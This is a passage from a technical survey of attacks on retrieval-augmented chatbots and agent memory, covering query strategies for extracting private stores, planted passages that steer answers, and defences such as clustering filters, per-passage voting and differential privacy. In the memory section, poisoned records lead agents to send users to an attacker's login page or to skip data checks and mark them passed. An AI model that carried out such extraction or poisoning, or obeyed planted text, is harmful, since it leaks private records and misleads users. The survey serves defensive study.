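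The attacker starts from the store's general subject, such as healthcare. A language model lists related keywords and writes a question around each one. The program avoids keywords similar to those that led to "I don't know" or to irrelevant answers. After a useful answer it looks for a new keyword nearby. If question q received answer y, the new keyword w must satisfy

s(w, y) ≥ γ × s(q, y)

where s is cosine similarity and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Among the keywords that qualify, the program takes the one least similar to q. If the question and answer have a similarity of 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the new keyword needs a similarity of at least 0.4 to the answer. The next question therefore stays near material that the store evidently holds, but moves away from what the last question covered. The program abandons a line of questions once the questions or answers start to repeat.

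Wang and colleagues report that IKEA extracted over 91% of text chunks, with a 96% success rate, while evading filters on both queries and answers. The query filters checked for suspicious intent and keywords. The answer filter blocked any response with a ROUGE-L score above 50 against a stored document, which stops copying but not paraphrasing.

A paraphrased answer mixes facts from the store with the model's general knowledge. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* describes a way to separate the two by comparing the chatbot's answers with those of a language model that has no store. The method identified the private information with over 90% accuracy when the store covered a single subject area.

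Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, argue that IKEA wastes queries by staying close to its recent answers. Their program, RAGCRAWLER, keeps a graph of all the information it has collected and looks for gaps. Suppose a support chatbot has described storage, replication and login faults, but has given fixes only for the last two. The storage fault has no fix attached in the graph, so the program asks the chatbot for one.

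The program tries to maximize coverage, the share of the store's documents that the search has retrieved at least once:

coverage = |D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| / |D|

D(q) is the set of documents retrieved for question q, B is the number of questions, and D is the whole store. An attacker who always asked the question with the highest expected gain would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected coverage. Real attackers cannot calculate that gain because they never see which documents the search retrieved. RAGCRAWLER instead estimates the gain from the growth of its graph, so the 63% guarantee does not apply to it.

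The tests used stores of 1,000 documents, and the search returned ten for each question. After 1,000 questions, RAGCRAWLER had covered 67% of a store on average, IKEA 46% and RAG-Thief, an older attack that continues from its latest answer, 10%. The number of questions needed for 70% coverage varied widely:

| Collection | RAGCRAWLER | IKEA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 568 | 1,231 |
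| Consumer health | 595 | 64% covered after 5,000 |
| Scientific papers | 1,163 | 56% covered after 5,000 |
| COVID-19 research | 4,040 | 20% covered after 5,000 |

Coverage overstates what the attacker gets, because an answer based on ten documents may use facts from only two of them. Yao and colleagues therefore also built new chatbots from the collected answers. Those built from RAGCRAWLER's answers could respond to 38% to 53% of test questions. On scientific papers, IKEA covered 51% of the store, but the chatbot built from its answers responded to only 2% of questions.

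### Facts that no single answer gives away

RAGCRAWLER sends queries that the service would answer for any customer, and the harm comes from the number of queries. Combining permitted answers can also reveal information that the system would withhold if asked for it directly.

Suppose a personnel chatbot gives only totals. It tells a user that four people in the Leeds office took medical leave last year, and later that three people in that office outside the finance team did. If the Leeds finance team has one member, the user now knows that this person took medical leave. A filter that checks each answer separately would allow both, since neither total identifies anyone by itself. To catch the problem, the system would have to compare each answer with earlier ones and have the size of the finance team on record, which the user may have found on the company's website.

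How a store arranges its contents also affects how much each answer reveals. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared whole documents, fixed-length chunks and a graph of short facts. For the same amount of retrieved text, attackers obtained the least private information from chunks and the most from the graph, which keeps the facts and drops the surrounding prose.

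### Four defences compared

That benchmark tests six attacks against four defences on the same systems. It measures how efficiently an attack explores a store by dividing the number of different target documents retrieved by the total number retrieved, including repeats. A rate of 60% means that 60 of every 100 retrieved documents were new.

One defence discards documents whose similarity to the query is below a threshold. Its effect depends on how the attack writes its queries:

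| Attack | How it chooses the next query | New documents, no defence | New documents, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Tokens that land far from everything already extracted | 61% | 24% |
| Random embeddings | Tokens that land near a randomly chosen English text | 57% | 29% |
| CopyBreak | New subjects, alternating with text that might adjoin an extracted passage | 27% | 22% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions | 25% | 31% |

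DGEA explores best when no defense is in place, but its strings of tokens are not natural language and match the stored documents weakly. It also needs the same embedding model as the victim. IKEA's questions match real documents well, so most of what they retrieve passes the similarity threshold. IKEA's rate rises, probably because the threshold reduces the total number of documents retrieved. A threshold of 0.5 or more stops nearly all the attacks, but it also hides many documents that honest users need.

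Another defence uses a language model to reject queries that look like extraction attempts. It blocked most queries from the other five attacks but was ineffective against IKEA. Instructions to withhold private text also worked less well against IKEA than against the other attacks.

The fourth defence, summarizing, mainly removes exact wording. On Vietnamese medical questions, it reduced the word overlap between DGEA's answers and the stored text from 99% to 13%. IKEA's overlap was 2% before any defence, partly because the benchmark compares each IKEA answer with all the retrieved documents at once. A publisher concerned mainly with verbatim copying might accept IKEA's paraphrases, but a hospital could not, because a paraphrased diagnosis still reveals private information.

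### Limits on the number of questions

A query budget caps how many questions each user may ask. Under a cap of 100 questions a day, RAGCRAWLER would need six days to cover 70% of the 1,000 doctor–patient conversations and 41 days for the COVID-19 research. An attacker with six accounts could cover the same share of the conversations in one day. At $20 per 1,000 queries, the price Yao and colleagues quote for a commercial search service, the questions would cost between $11 and $81.

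Large stores benefit more. If the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of documents, covering 70% of 100,000 conversations would require about 57,000 questions, which would take more than a year and a half at 100 a day. *SNAPRAG* (November 2026) points out that attacks guided by a language model often need a large and unpredictable number of queries, and describes one that lets the attacker set the number in advance.

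Query limits do little against the other aims. A membership test needs 30 questions, and the custom GPTs leaked text after one or two, so a limit low enough to stop those attacks would make the chatbot useless.

### Differential privacy for retrieved text

Filters and budgets are meant to detect or slow down an attacker. Differential privacy, which Sage applied to feature statistics, limits what anyone can learn from an answer, however they phrase the question. In retrieval, a single document replaces the single record in Sage's formula. Adding or removing that document can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. This limits how well a membership test can tell whether the document is in the store.

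A noisy vote can achieve this. The system divides the retrieved documents into, say, 50 groups, and the language model proposes the next word of the answer from each group separately. The system counts the proposals for each word, adds random noise to the counts and outputs the word with the highest total. Removing one patient's letter changes at most one group's vote, and the noise hides that change.

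The drawback is that a fact found in only one letter gets one vote out of 50 and is almost always outvoted. The chatbot can still describe a drug's usual side effects, because many letters mention them, but it cannot tell a doctor which patient had an unusual reaction. Sage's noise has the same drawback for lookups of one customer, but it matters more here because many companies use retrieval to find single documents like these.

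Repetition also weakens the guarantee, which covers one document at a time. If the same secret appears in m documents, the limit for removing all of them is e^(mε), taking δ as zero. For ε = 0.1:

| Documents containing the secret | How much more likely they can make an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 148 times |

A private phone number in the signature of 50 emails therefore has almost no protection. The vote cannot distinguish it from a widely known medical fact, because each appears in many documents. A company can instead apply the limit to all the documents about one person together, but that requires more noise, and someone has to find every document that mentions the person, including other people's emails that quote the number.

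As in Sage, the ε values add up, so 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 100, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with every question.

The company can instead use a differentially private method once to write a synthetic corpus, then let the chatbot search only that. Further questions cause no additional privacy loss because the answers never draw on the original documents again. The limits on rare and repeated facts still apply, and the company uses more of its privacy budget whenever it generates a new version from updated records.

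Rewriting documents without calibrated noise gives no such guarantee. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) introduced SAGE (unrelated to Sage), which replaces the whole store with rewritten text. In tests by Qi, Sahu and colleagues on *Harry Potter* and Pokémon texts, SAGE was the most effective of the defences that act on wording. The answers still scored an average of 53 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the retrieved text. Some similarity is unavoidable because the rewritten documents must remain useful.

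They estimate that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost $217 and rewriting 517,000 Enron emails about $6,100, and that each would take more than ten days. Many companies could afford to do that once, but a support desk whose articles change every day would have to keep rewriting them, and its chatbot would give customers old answers until the rewriting caught up.

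## Detecting and outvoting planted passages, from 2024

The first defences against planted passages examined only the five or ten passages that a search returned, and tried to remove or outvote the planted ones before the language model answered. This is far less work than checking millions of stored passages, and a company can usually add it without retraining its models. But as *DenialRAG* (2026) points out, such defences act only after the attacker has poisoned the store. The planted passage stays there, so every later question needs the same check.

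A detector needs some trait that distinguishes planted passages from legitimate ones. Researchers have tried odd wording, close resemblance between passages and unusual influence on the model.

### Odd wording

A perplexity filter catches near-gibberish, such as the passages of Zhong and colleagues, by measuring how badly a language model predicts each token from the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ))

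Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, and if every token had a probability of 1/5,000, it would be 5,000. The filter discards passages whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested this filter on three attacks. It removed at least 99.6% of the passages from Phantom and the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which both swap tokens freely. It removed only 21% to 62% of the passages from the third attack, Adversarial Decoding, which has a language model suggest the added words and keeps those that read naturally. Attacks such as CorruptRAG, in which a language model writes the whole passage, leave the filter even less to detect. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, note that such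 text is often more fluent than genuine web pages, so a strict threshold could remove mostly genuine passages.

Kim and colleagues' own detector, GMTP, tests only the words that matter most to the search:

1. It uses the embedding model's gradients to find up to ten tokens that contribute most to the passage's similarity to the question.
2. It hides each of these tokens in turn, and a small language model estimates how likely the hidden token was.
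3. It averages the five lowest probabilities.
4. It discards the passage if the average is below a tenth of the usual value for relevant passages.

On Natural Questions, the average was about 29% for relevant passages and at most 0.03% for planted ones, so a threshold near 3% separated them. GMTP removed over 99% of the planted passages from all three attacks, including Adversarial Decoding, and cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 3.5%. Natural-sounding additions didn't help the attacker much, because words chosen to raise a similarity score were still unlikely in their context. The filter also removed some useful passages, and on MS MARCO, search quality without an attack fell from 0.171 to 0.132 or lower.

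A false help article in plain prose may contain no such words. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP could miss naturally written falsehoods, which they did not test. They add that an attacker who does not optimize the text cannot be sure the search will return it. But in a later experiment by Samuel Korn, ordinary false passages reached the top ten for about 62% of questions.

### Close resemblance

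An attacker who plants five texts to support one false answer usually produces five similar texts. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to detect them. It splits the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method, and looks for a suspiciously tight group. Before discarding the group, it checks how many word sequences the passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages along with a single planted one.

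A single planted text has no companions to resemble. TrustRAG therefore has a second stage, in which the language model first writes down what it already knows about the question. It then compares this with the passages, sets aside conflicting or irrelevant ones, and answers from whichever source looks more reliable. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success with one planted text per question and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model:

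| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| Clustering only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| Clustering and comparison | 13% | 11% | 12% |

Nearly all the protection against a single text came from the model's own knowledge, which was unusually good here. On Natural Questions, the same model answered 70% of questions correctly with no documents, and 69% with retrieved documents and no attack. A support chatbot gets less of this protection, because its model has probably never seen the company's single sign-on settings. If the model remembers an old version of them, the comparison may reject a true update.

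TrustRAG's effect on accuracy when there is no attack also varies with the model. Zhou and colleagues found no loss on Natural Questions with Mistral. When Kim and colleagues tested TrustRAG with an older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 36%.

*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a newer clustering defence, published in October, that makes no extra calls to a language model. Its acknowledged weaknesses are that the pattern may be too faint to detect when the search returns only a few planted passages, and that honest passages that closely agree can look like a coordinated attack. Five help articles written from one company template might well look like one, for example.

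TRIS, the defence by Munir and colleagues, retrieves 50 passages, embeds them again with a second embedding model and keeps the largest cluster. When five of the 50 are planted, the largest cluster is likely to contain genuine passages. TRIS also discards passages whose opening nearly repeats the question, as black-box PoisonedRAG's texts do. If the two checks give different results, a language model compares each passage with the model's own answer. TRIS reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA.

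### Unusual influence over the model

The last kind of detector examines the language model's internal attention weights, which the model assigns to earlier tokens as it writes. A planted passage that determines the answer has to influence the model more than the surrounding passages do, so it can receive unusually high attention. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) uses this sign in its AV Filter, which also worked on planted passages that looked natural to people.

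This sign is harder for attackers to avoid because it results from the effect they want. But a legitimate passage may also draw most of the model's attention if it is the only one of ten that answers the question. The filter also needs access to the model's internal weights, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits the influence of a planted passage without having to find it. The system gives the language model one passage at a time and combines the resulting answers, so a planted passage can affect only one of the answers being combined. It also can't discredit the other passages by calling them outdated, as CorruptRAG's texts do, because the model never reads them together.

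For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages, every planted passage leads to the same false answer, and a sound passage that does not address the question leads to "I don't know":

| Planted passages | Sound passages | Sound ones that address the question | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
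| 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

One planted passage loses to nine sound ones, and would lose even if only two of the nine addressed the question. In the last vote, three planted passages win although the other seven are sound, because too few of those seven address the question. Voting therefore works only if the sound passages that address the question outnumber the planted ones. A company with one help article on each topic would often not meet this condition, since two planted passages could outvote the only useful article.

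Planted passages push the lowest-ranked results out of the vote. If the leading answer among the remaining sound passages is more than k′ votes ahead of the next, k′ planted passages cannot change the outcome, and the result is certified. In the first two rows, k′ is one and the right answer leads by nine and by two votes, so both results are certain. In the third, k′ is three and the right answer leads by only two, so there is no guarantee.

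Open questions are harder to vote on because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in at least three answers or a fifth of all answers given, whichever is smaller. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords alone. With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a single planted passage about Mount Fuji has no effect. In the third case above, only five passages produce answers, so one appearance is enough and both the true and false keywords survive. The model has to choose between them without seeing how many answers contained each.

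Another version combines the answers while the model writes them. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when reading each passage separately. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so one planted passage can change a token's total by at most 1. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the attacker can't displace it.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten Google results per question, one of which the attacker could control. They used 100 questions from each collection and two models with 7 billion parameters:

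| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, open | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, open | 53–62% | 26–36% |

A certified accuracy of 71% means that the answers to 71 of the 100 test questions stay correct whatever the attacker writes in that one passage and wherever it ranks, even if the attacker knows the question, the models and the whole defence. Attacks do not necessarily succeed on the other 29. The system may get some of them wrong even without an attack, and others may stay correct under attack although this has not been proven. In tests with real attacks, at most 15% succeeded on the open questions, compared with 37% to 97% without RobustRAG.

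The certificate covers only the generation step. It assumes that at most one of the ten passages is bad, which nobody can guarantee for a shared wiki that an insider can edit. Computing it also requires the clean passages and the right answer, so a company can use it to evaluate a system but not to certify the reply to a live question. Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten are planted. This helps explain why Kim and colleagues, who planted five texts per question and retrieved ten passages, found that PoisonedRAG still succeeded against RobustRAG on 54% of questions from Natural Questions.

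Answering from each passage separately also suits questions that need only one passage. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough to answer where the director of that film was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts. They also found RobustRAG between 1.2 and 3.7 times slower than an ordinary pipeline. The slowdown is less than tenfold, even with ten separate calls, because each call reads only one passage.

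### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

The inventors of most of these defences ran their own tests. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. By default, the search returned five texts and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for three of the attacks. The CorruptRAG column shows results for the ordinary-prose version of that attack. JamOracle plants texts that make the system refuse to answer.

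| Defence | Black-box PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | JamOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 87% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| Filter for unusual vector lengths | 61% | 89% | 87% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 97% |
| InstructRAG: instructions to read sceptically | 57% | 62% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG: comparison with the model's knowledge | 58% | 69% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 11% |
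| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect, even against white-box PoisonedRAG, whose success rate fell from 64% to 63%. Kim and colleagues had removed nearly all of that attack's passages with the same kind of filter. Each team had to choose a threshold, which may explain the difference and is a reason to be cautious about the filter. The filter for vector lengths had little to detect because the benchmark's search used cosine similarity, which gives longer vectors no advantage.

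Telling the model to read sceptically stopped the refusals but not most of the false answers. A well-written falsehood is harder to spot than an unhelpful refusal because it looks like an answer. RobustRAG did fairly well considering that most of the five retrieved passages in these tests were planted, far more than its certificate covers.

TrustRAG was clearly the best defence. The seven attacks that aim at a chosen answer succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time against it. Under these attacks, the system answered about 70% of questions correctly, so around a quarter of its answers were neither right nor what the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even TrustRAG offers only partial protection. Its results also depend on questions about public facts, whose answers GPT-4o-mini may know without any documents.

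In the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also found a remedy that requires no detector, which is to add more texts containing the correct answers. With a medium amount added to the Natural Questions collection, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and CorruptRAG's from 88% to 50%. With a large amount, the rates fell to 3% and 20%. In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct text per question, so planted texts had little competition. Companies normally try to keep one authoritative page on each topic, which is good documentation practice but works against this remedy.

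The choice of language model helped less. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant of the ten models tested. Planted instructions succeeded against it 65% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o-mini. But CorruptRAG's template version still succeeded 85% of the time.

### One planted document in four kinds of system

Most of the benchmark's tests used a plain pipeline with one search and one answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, asked whether attacks survive in systems that do more with what they find. In May 2026, Korn published tests on 921 Natural Questions, with one planted document per question and GPT-5-mini as the language model in four systems:

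- The plain pipeline retrieves ten passages and answers once.
- The agent decides what to search for and can search again before answering.
- In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds, and another call writes the final answer.
- The recursive system receives every passage from all the Wikipedia articles that appear in the first 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes code to search and compare them, and calls itself on parts of the text.

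Korn compared an ordinary false passage with a CorruptRAG passage that gave the same false answer. The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted passage:

| System | Accuracy without an attack | Ordinary false passage | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 92% | 49% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92% | 15% | 43.8% |
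| Debate | 57% | 45% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 92% | 16% | 24.4% |

The agent seems to gain by looking for a second source. It took a median of 11 seconds per question, against 6.4 for the plain pipeline, so this protection adds little time. The recursive system took 79.5 seconds. The attack may succeed less often against the recursive system because that system compares sources better, or simply because it has 2,600 passages to set against the planted one instead of nine. Korn's experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

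Even without an attack, the debate system failed to reach a definite answer on 41% of questions. Korn rebuilt it from published code and ran it with a different kind of model, so the result is weak evidence against debate in general.

Zhang and colleagues' planted texts also worked in many fuller systems, including agents that retrieve past solutions from memory. They worked less often in conversations of several turns, where the system rewrites the question before searching and may no longer find the planted text. Systems that search only when they need to were also harder to attack, because the planted text sometimes never reached the model.

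### Retrievers, duplicate sources and rerankers

A company can also change how it searches. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of seven settings on 100 matched pairs of questions. On average, search that follows links between related documents was 17 percentage points less likely than BM25 keyword search to return a planted passage, and embedding search was four points less likely. But each planted passage began with a sentence that contained the question, which makes keyword search more likely to return it. The gibberish passages of Zhong and colleagues worked only against embedding search, so the safest retriever depends on the attack.

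Returning five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by nine percentage points. A longer list can still be safer if the extra passages help answer the question. In the benchmark's original Natural Questions collection, the extra passages mostly didn't help, and most attacks worked about as well with 30 retrieved passages as with five. In the collections with more correct passages, retrieving more also brought in more planted ones, but most attacks did not become more effective.

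Pereira and colleagues also copied the documents into a second database. When the copy was clean, the planted passage ranked about 1.7 places lower. When both databases contained planted passages, that benefit nearly disappeared. In voting, a copy counts as another vote even though it isn't an independent source, so if a company indexes the same wiki twice, an attacker who edits one page may get two votes.

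Many commercial systems include a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the results. Because it compares the actual words instead of two separately computed vectors, it can notice that a question pasted in front of a passage does not fit. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers only on honest documents. They also attached the question to every candidate, so that repeating it gave planted passages no advantage. With one of the rerankers, success rates on 500 Natural Questions fell sharply:

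| Attack | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 73% | 35% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, ordinary prose | 85% | 27% |

Accuracy without an attack rose from 33% to 37%, so this defence also improved the service. However, the attacks in the table were designed without a reranker in mind. Yang and colleagues then wrote passages that state the false answer directly in an encyclopedic tone, and used the reranker's parameters to choose small character changes to about 1% of the text. This new attack worked against systems with rerankers even with a single planted document.

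### Better reasoning or better evidence

Korn argues for defending the stage at which the model reasons about what it has read, because CorruptRAG's advantage over an ordinary false passage comes only partly from the search returning its passages more often. The rest comes from their wording, an effect Korn measured on questions where both kinds of passage had reached the system.

| System | Advantage from more frequent retrieval | Advantage from wording |
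|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 18 points | 32 points |
| Agent | 4 points | 30 points |
| Recursive | 0 points | 8 points |
| Debate | 20 points | −2 points |

In three of the four systems, most of the advantage came from the wording. Korn therefore recommends instructing the model to question claims about other sources, checking that its answer matches the evidence, and training it to judge credibility. These measures could help any system that reads retrieved text, and the large differences between systems show that how a model uses its evidence matters.

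Xu and colleagues' survey suggests a more pessimistic view. It describes a "signal mismatch" in which many defences rely on planted text looking unusual, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection. On this view, a better detector will not help much, because a well-forged help article contains nothing unusual to detect. Better reasoning has the same limitation if it uses only the text.

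Korn's results partly support both views. The agent's extra searches cut the success rate of ordinary false passages from 49% to 15%, so reasoning helped when accurate sources could contradict the false claim. The searches helped much less against CorruptRAG, which gives the model a reason to dismiss those sources. Phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data" appeared in 63% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 34% for the plain pipeline. More searching apparently had not made the agent more likely to question the claim.

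The split also explains only why one attack works better than another. Even if instructions removed the whole advantage of CorruptRAG's wording, the plain pipeline would still accept about half of the ordinary false passages. Reasoning is worth defending, but it needs evidence that the attacker did not write, such as an independent source, the model's own knowledge or a reliable record of who wrote the page.

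### Attackers who know the defence

A low success rate means little if the attacker did not know about the defence. The main tests of GMTP and TrustRAG used existing attacks, as did the benchmark, and Korn's attacker did not adapt to the four systems. Other teams have tested attackers who change their methods:

| Defence | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Anything, in one passage out of ten | Certified accuracy of 69–71% on multiple-choice questions and 26–38% on open ones |
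| AV Filter | Repeatedly altered the planted passage to get past the filter | Success on 22% of questions on average, and 35% at most |
| TRIS | Reworded the question copied into each passage | Success on 32% of Natural Questions, or 15% with the language-model check always on |

Only the RobustRAG row covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The AV Filter test used 20 questions from each collection, chosen largely because earlier attacks had succeeded on them, and the attacks took a long time to run. Munir and colleagues described two stronger kinds of attacker, who know TRIS's second embedding model or its exact thresholds, but did not test them. Nearly all the reworded passages passed TRIS's check for copied questions, and the language-model check that compensated for this added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

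In several tests of adaptive attacks, the attacker only rewrites the planted passages. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested whether its filter, RAGuard, still caught planted texts after GPT-4 paraphrased them in one test and people rewrote them in another. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tried synonyms, new sentence structures and a mixture of methods against RAGDefender, a clustering defence. RAGDefender resisted these attacks much better than RobustRAG, against which they succeeded 73% to 80% of the time. RobustRAG probably did worse because the attacks planted more passages than a vote can withstand. Rewriting is a useful first test, but it is weaker than an attack that keeps improving the text based on the filter's response.

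Evading a defence can also make an attack less harmful. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a defence that samples passages and removes those that contradict the others. Planted instructions designed to avoid contradiction were more likely to get through, but did less damage even in a system with no defence. At rank 25 they got through at nearly the same rate as ordinary planted instructions (12.6% against 12.3%), because the system rarely sampled passages that far down the list.

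Combined defences can fail together when their layers rely on the same retrieved passages. The three layers of *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1% on the full Natural Questions collection, but adaptive attacks then exposed this weakness. If the planted passages agree with one another and outnumber the useful honest ones, a second check that compares the same passages may make the same mistake as the first.

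## Agent memory written by outsiders, from 2024

A retrieval filter checks the passages for each question separately. But an agent with memory can read a planted passage once, save a note about it, and act on the note weeks later in an unrelated task, even if someone has since deleted the passage.

### From a web page to a saved preference

Suppose Alice pastes a setup guide from a website into the support chat and asks what an error message means. One line of the guide states that this customer wants every reply to include a link to a certain login page, which belongs to an attacker.

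1. The program adds the guide to the prompt, and the model reads it with Alice's question.
2. The model explains the error. In its summary of the turn, it lists the link among Alice's preferences.
3. The program saves the summary under C1001, as it does after every turn.
4. Three weeks later, Alice asks about an invoice. The agent looks up its memory, finds the preference and adds the link to its answer.

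The attack works if the model summarizes the guide without recording who made the claim, even if the model doesn't obey the guide. By step 4, the prompt contains no outside text, and the note has the same form as one that came from Alice.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks software risks, included this danger in its 2026 list for agents as ASI06, memory and context poisoning. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), a summary by a vendor of agent memory software, defines it as an attacker's content entering an agent's persistent memory, so that the agent acts on it in later sessions. Vectorize adds that the effect can come long after the attack, and that anything that can write to memory gains influence over the agent. The category also covers vector databases, so it would include a forged help article. Ordinary prompt injection has a separate entry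 in another OWASP list because its effect ends with the session.

### Direct writes and a trigger

Early research assumed a powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can write a few records directly into an agent's memory and choose a trigger phrase that activates them. Each record pairs a normal request containing the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. The agent uses retrieved records as worked examples, so it tends to copy the action.

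The attacker uses the embedding model's parameters to find a phrase with a low value of

−(average distance from triggered requests to clusters of ordinary ones) + λ × (average distance from triggered requests to their own centre)

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The phrase must also read naturally and lead the model to the harmful action. Requests that contain it end up close together in an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the nearest records are the attacker's.

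Chen and colleagues tested three agents using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models: a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages and a health-records agent with 700 experiences. They planted two to 20 poisoned records in each agent's memory. On average, the search returned only poisoned records in 81.2% of tests, and the harmful outcome occurred in 62.6%. The agents handled requests without the trigger almost as well as before.

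The 62.6% may include mistakes the agents would have made without an attack. In one set of tests with Llama 3, the health-records agent took the attacker's chosen action in only 22% of the cases where the search returned the poisoned records, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 66% of all tests. With no attack, that agent answered only 38% of questions correctly. A more basic limitation is that the trigger has to appear in the victim's own request, where an attacker usually can't put it.

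### Ordinary questions and a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that uses only questions any user can send. It removes the need for write access and a trigger, but it requires all users to share one memory. Companies may want a shared memory because an agent with many past cases has better examples to follow.

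The agents in these tests save each question together with the reasoning that answered it. Attackers can't edit the record, but they can influence what the agent writes in it. Suppose they want questions about patient A to return data about patient B:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now under B's number.
2. The agent's reasoning begins with that claim and then looks up B. The program saves the question and the reasoning.
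3. The attacker asks similar questions that contain less and less of the claim. Each time, the search returns earlier records as examples, and the agent repeats their reasoning.
4. In the last records, the question is entirely ordinary, but the reasoning still replaces A with B.

The search compares a new question with the saved questions and ignores the reasoning, so when a doctor later asks about patient A, it is likely to return one of these records. The agent may then copy the false step and report B's prescription. The shortening in step 3 matters because a saved question with an odd claim attached would match the doctor's question less well.

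| Agent | What the attacker swapped | Attack questions that produced a harmful record | Later questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4 | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, GPT-4 | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Answers | 100% | 68.9% |

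The attacker needed only 10 to 15 questions for each swap, but the memories were nearly empty. The health-records agent began with four records and the others with none, and ordinary users added 30 to 50 more during the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% for patient swaps but stayed above 80% for medication and product swaps.

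Vectorize quotes success rates of 80% to over 99% for attacks on agent memory, citing AgentPoison and MINJA among others. On average, those two attacks reached such rates only for retrieving or saving harmful records. AgentPoison produced the attacker's intended final result 62.6% of the time on average, and MINJA did so 76.8% of the time.

### False successes and a single message

An agent that learns from records of its past successes may also learn from false ones. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used a README, the file that introduces a software project, to plant false records in the memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The records recommended shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed, and carried the labels "validated" and "safe".

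Ten of the 110 records in the resulting memory were false. Over 12 test requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false. The agent combined the results of a keyword search and an embedding search, so a false record needed to rank high in only one of them.

This is weaker evidence than MINJA's. Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the test requests, and measured what the agent retrieved but not whether it took the shortcuts. The agent also had to run code from the README to build the poisoned memory. An attacker who can get an agent to run code can usually do more immediate damage.

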